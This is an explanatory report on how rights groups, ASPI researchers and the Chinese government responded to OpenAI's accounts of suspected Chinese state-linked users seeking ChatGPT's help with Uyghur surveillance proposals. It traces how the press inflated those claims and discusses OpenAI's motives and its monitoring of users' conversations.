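OpenAI published another threat report in August, on a covert Russian influence operation, according to *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026). In October it reported on Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

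## How did rights groups, China analysts and Beijing respond?

Uyghur and Chinese rights groups relayed OpenAI's findings without adding evidence about either case. Researchers at an Australian think tank published separate evidence that the Chinese state wants language models for monitoring Uyghurs. That evidence concerns monitoring what people write and say, not where they travel. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the October findings in general terms.

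### The rights groups

The World Uyghur Congress, an umbrella organisation for Uyghur groups abroad, mentioned the October report in a weekly brief. The Indian news agency ANI reported in *China's tech tyranny unveiled* (10 October 2025) that the brief covered the Uyghur-related request, the social media probe and the bans, then a reception in Washington and a webinar on non-violence. ANI did not quote the brief directly, so some of the wording may be the agency's. All the details about the two users came from OpenAI.

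The case also appeared in *The Uyghur Reader* (2025), a fortnightly digest in which staff at the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, compile other people's work. The item summarised a CNN story by Lyngaas and Sciutto, *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*, and linked to OpenAI's report.

Several accounts seem to repeat a small mistake. OpenAI described the people the system would look for as "Uyghur-related and high-risk", so a traveller would have to meet both conditions. Lyngaas and Sciutto wrote of the Uyghur minority and *other* "high-risk" people, which sounds like all Uyghurs plus some additional group. ANI and the Uyghur Human Rights Project repeated the "other". The user may have wanted a category that broad, but OpenAI did not report that.

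Campaign for Uyghurs published the Yale students' report in April 2026. Its founder, Rushan Abbas, also chairs the World Uyghur Congress's executive committee, so the two groups are not entirely independent of each other. Cota and colleagues mentioned OpenAI's findings in one sentence, in a list of the kinds of AI that China has used or tried to use against Uyghurs, and gave no further detail about the request.

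Human Rights in China, an organisation founded by Chinese students and scholars, covered both of OpenAI's reports. Its February item, in *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2025), followed The New York Times closely and quoted the group's executive director, Zhou Fengsuo, as saying that new technology allows a "fine-tuned control of population". Zhou had made the remark to Radio Free Asia about a different report on Chinese surveillance, as The Tribune's *China's AI-driven surveillance expands, threatening privacy and global security* shows, but readers could easily take it as a comment on Peer Review. The *HRIC Weekly Brief* of 14 October 2025 was more careful, keeping OpenAI's phrase "appeared to be linked". It mentioned the proposals for monitoring social media but left out the one about Uyghur travel.

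None of these groups could see ChatGPT's logs, so they could hardly have confirmed the requests themselves. But they do hear from Uyghurs, and testimony from a traveller whom the police had stopped because of an advance booking would have been evidence that a warning system existed. None of the summaries included such testimony.

### Separate evidence from Australia

Two months after OpenAI's October report, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government on security, published a long study called *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). It drew on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and original tests of Chinese models. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the work, and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch was one of the outside reviewers.

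They found that the Chinese government is developing software to analyse public sentiment in minority languages, especially Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing some of it. The software is meant to process text, video and audio, and its stated purpose is to help the state monitor and control communication in these languages. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle the languages too poorly for this. Few customers would pay for a good Uyghur model, so the state is funding the work. China also wants to use the technology on the same groups in countries along the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme.

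This evidence makes the background to OpenAI's cases more credible because it comes from Chinese documents instead of ChatGPT conversations. The Peer Review operators were also interested in Uyghurs abroad. But evidence of a state programme can't show who was behind a ChatGPT account, and software that processes Uyghur speech wouldn't help match train tickets with police files. Qianyue might not have needed such software either, because the protest announcements its promoters uploaded were in English, which ordinary models handle well.

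Ryan and colleagues also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and concluded that AI now does much of the work, but companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. A tool that looked for "ethnic, religious and political content" would probably have needed people too. The study also names the Chinese company iFlyTek as a major supplier of systems based on language models to the police, courts and prisons. Institutions with a domestic supplier have little need for ChatGPT, which fits OpenAI's view that it had found individuals, not whole agencies, using its service.

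ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, introduced the study in stronger language. Its article *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argued that the Chinese Communist Party is "already using generative AI to deepen its repression". That may be true of censorship, but for the minority-language systems the study reports development and some testing.

### Beijing's reply

CNN asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about the October report. Lyngaas and Sciutto reported that Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson, replied, "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China." Liu added that China was building an AI governance system "with distinct national characteristics" that balanced development and security, and cited ethical guidelines and laws on algorithms, generative AI and data security.

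Liu's comments, as quoted by CNN, did not address the probe, the travel proposal or whether Chinese officials use ChatGPT. The accusation was hard to answer because OpenAI had not named a person, agency or city, so the embassy did not know whom to ask.

Liu cited real rules, but they don't disprove the claim about surveillance. According to Ryan and colleagues, the rules require AI providers to detect and restrict content that "subverts state power" or "harms the national image". One national standard requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. A company could follow these rules and still sell the police a tool for monitoring critics. "Security" in Chinese AI policy also includes the political stability of the state, so Liu's "balance" would not necessarily protect a Uyghur traveller from the police.

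China's foreign ministry seems to have said nothing about either report at its briefings in the following days. Its published transcripts for 24 and 25 February 2025, just after the Peer Review report, and for 9 and 10 October, just after the later one, contain no questions about OpenAI. The ministry has been known to leave questions out of its transcripts, so a reporter may have asked anyway. It did reject another accusation on 9 October, when its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called an allegation of Chinese spying in Britain "pure fabrication".

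In February 2026 Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, responded to OpenAI's report on a campaign against Japan's prime minister, not to these cases. Savov reports in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* that she did not see "any basis for this accusation".

### How the claim grew

eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT* kept OpenAI's wording from February 2025, that the Peer Review operators "claimed to have used" their tool. The New York Times instead credited the tool to a "Chinese security operation", and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted part of that story. In its version, Human Rights in China wrote that the tool "was being used" to gather reports. A sales claim had become a working system within four days.

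The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, changed the story further in its entry *Incident 939*. Its editors labelled the claims as alleged, but listed an AI system "deployed by Chinese state-linked actors" and named it Peer Review, which is OpenAI's name for the group of accounts. They also listed the dissident Cai Xia among those harmed, though she was a target in a separate case, Sponsored Discontent. OpenAI had not reported that the system was deployed or that it had harmed anyone.

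Accounts of the Uyghur-related request changed in similar ways. The Washington Times (2025) published one of the strongest versions nine days after OpenAI's report. The table shows how sources described the people behind the request and what those people wanted.

| Date | Source | Who asked | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | OpenAI | A user "likely connected to a government entity" | Help writing a proposal |
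| 7 October 2025 | Lyngaas and Sciutto | "Suspected Chinese government operatives" | Help writing a proposal |
| 10 October 2025 | ANI | "Suspected Chinese government-linked operatives" | To design monitoring systems |
| Mid-October 2025 | Uyghur Human Rights Project | "Suspected Chinese government operatives"; "state-linked actors" | To draft proposals and design systems |
| 16 October 2025 | The Washington Times | "The Chinese" | "To develop a software tool" |
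| April 2026 | Cota and colleagues | "CCP-linked entities" | Help designing surveillance tools |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | "Chinese government entities" | Help drafting a proposal |

CNN kept OpenAI's doubt by writing "suspected", but "operatives" suggests intelligence officers, and the user may have been a clerk or a contractor. The Washington Times partly corrected itself in its next paragraph by acknowledging that the user had asked only for a proposal. It then guessed that the user had stopped there to avoid alerting OpenAI's monitoring software. This is unlikely, because a person trying to avoid attention would probably not have typed "High-Risk Uyghur-Related" into an American chatbot.

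Neither these sources nor OpenAI offered new evidence for their stronger wording. OpenAI's June 2026 sentence links back to the October report, but it drops the word "likely" and refers to several entities instead of one user. The October report's summary had already mentioned accounts that "appeared linked to various" government entities, so the June sentence may simply combine that description with the case of the single user. OpenAI may also have learned more since October, but it hasn't said so, and the October wording is the better one to rely on.

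Ben Nimmo also went further when speaking to CNN than OpenAI did in writing. He said there was a "push" within China to use AI for large-scale surveillance, and that the Communist Party hoped to get "a little bit better" at something it had long been doing. The actions of a few individual users don't establish what the party intends. The Chinese procurement documents that ASPI studied are much better evidence of that.

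### Can outsiders check OpenAI's account?

OpenAI withheld the prompts in both cases, so nobody outside the company could tell if it had misread one or left out an innocent explanation. The nearest thing to a named critic on this point is Scott Nover of GZERO Media, an American outlet. In *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, he noted that cuts in the federal government would leave more of this work to private companies, which would have to "self-regulate but also self-report". He did not suggest that OpenAI had got anything wrong.

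Some analysts think critics expect too much of AI companies' threat reports. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, discusses these reports in general. It argues that the companies deserve some credit for openness even if some of their motives are self-serving, and it objects to judging them by the standards of the best specialist security companies. Cory Kennedy of the security ratings firm SecurityScorecard took OpenAI's October findings at face value in comments to SiliconANGLE (2025) and called for more transparency from vendors.

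OpenAI's work holds up in at least one case where outsiders had their own evidence. The October report included a group of Chinese-language hackers whose activity overlapped with campaigns that two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described. OpenAI wrote that at least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This is a good reason to trust the investigators' general competence, but it can't confirm what the Uyghur-related proposal contained, because no other company has published matching evidence.

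OpenAI could have good reasons to withhold prompts, which might identify a user or teach others how to avoid detection. Those reasons apply less to the number of accounts or the dates of the activity. Publishing these would have revealed very little that was sensitive, and would have helped readers judge whether Peer Review was an office of thirty people or a side project run by three colleagues.

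### OpenAI's interest in "democratic AI"

OpenAI began its account of the October requests by citing policy proposals it had submitted in March 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting views for a national AI plan. In the submission, OpenAI called for "democratic AI", which it defines as AI "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for". This includes stopping authoritarian governments from using AI to gain power and control their citizens, so the banned accounts gave OpenAI a useful example for its argument. OpenAI also warned that China was making "real progress" on an autocratic version of AI.

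OpenAI had commercial reasons to make this argument. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model with abilities similar to ChatGPT's at a fraction of the cost, and the release alarmed American officials. A government that fears Chinese AI is more likely to support an American developer. In a June 2026 report, OpenAI described data centres, which it needs for its own business, as a foundation of American technological leadership. In the same report, it accused a probable Chinese operation of spreading false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, so it was investigating a campaign against itself.

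This objection is an inference from OpenAI's reports. Forrester's remark about self-serving motives was not about these cases, and Liu Pengyu did not raise the point in the statement CNN quoted.

OpenAI probably didn't invent the threat. The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI too, since its own product had polished the sales pitches and fixed the code. A company inventing a Chinese threat would probably have described something more impressive than a request for help with a proposal, and would not have added that it couldn't confirm whether the system existed. OpenAI's interests are more likely to have affected which cases it chose and how it presented them. It called the October chapter on China an example of "authoritarian-linked abuses", and none of that report's seven case studies was about surveillance by a democratic government.

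CNN asked OpenAI whether it knew of American military or intelligence agencies using ChatGPT for hacking. The company did not answer directly and referred to its policy of using AI in support of democracy. This suggests that "democratic AI" depends partly on who uses the model, not only on what they do with it.

Ryan and colleagues also contrast democracies with China, but are more critical of the democracies, citing racial profiling by predictive policing software and wrongful debt collection by automated welfare systems. They note that the second Trump administration dropped civil rights protections from federal AI policy in 2025, which makes OpenAI's "always" look optimistic. They see the difference as mostly one of intent, because such harms usually result from neglect in democracies and from deliberate policy in China.

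### Privacy

OpenAI caught these users by examining what they had typed into ChatGPT, which creates a privacy problem that none of the critics and analysts above raised. A Uyghur organiser in Berlin who asks ChatGPT to translate a protest announcement gives OpenAI much the same text as a Peer Review operator who uploads a screenshot of it. A scholar translating Chinese police tenders could look a lot like an official drafting one.

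Because OpenAI looks for patterns over many conversations, it should be less likely to ban the scholar over one odd request. But it may not examine fewer conversations, since it takes several to find a pattern. In its accounts of these cases, OpenAI did not explain how much of the search was automated, when a person began reading conversations, or how many innocent users the investigators looked at.

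The best defence of OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT use is that without it, the Peer Review operators could have kept using ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding protesters, and the protesters would not have known. The only penalty OpenAI reported in these cases, losing an account, was also mild. An activist who still objects can run an open-weight model on a private computer, though it may handle Uyghur badly.
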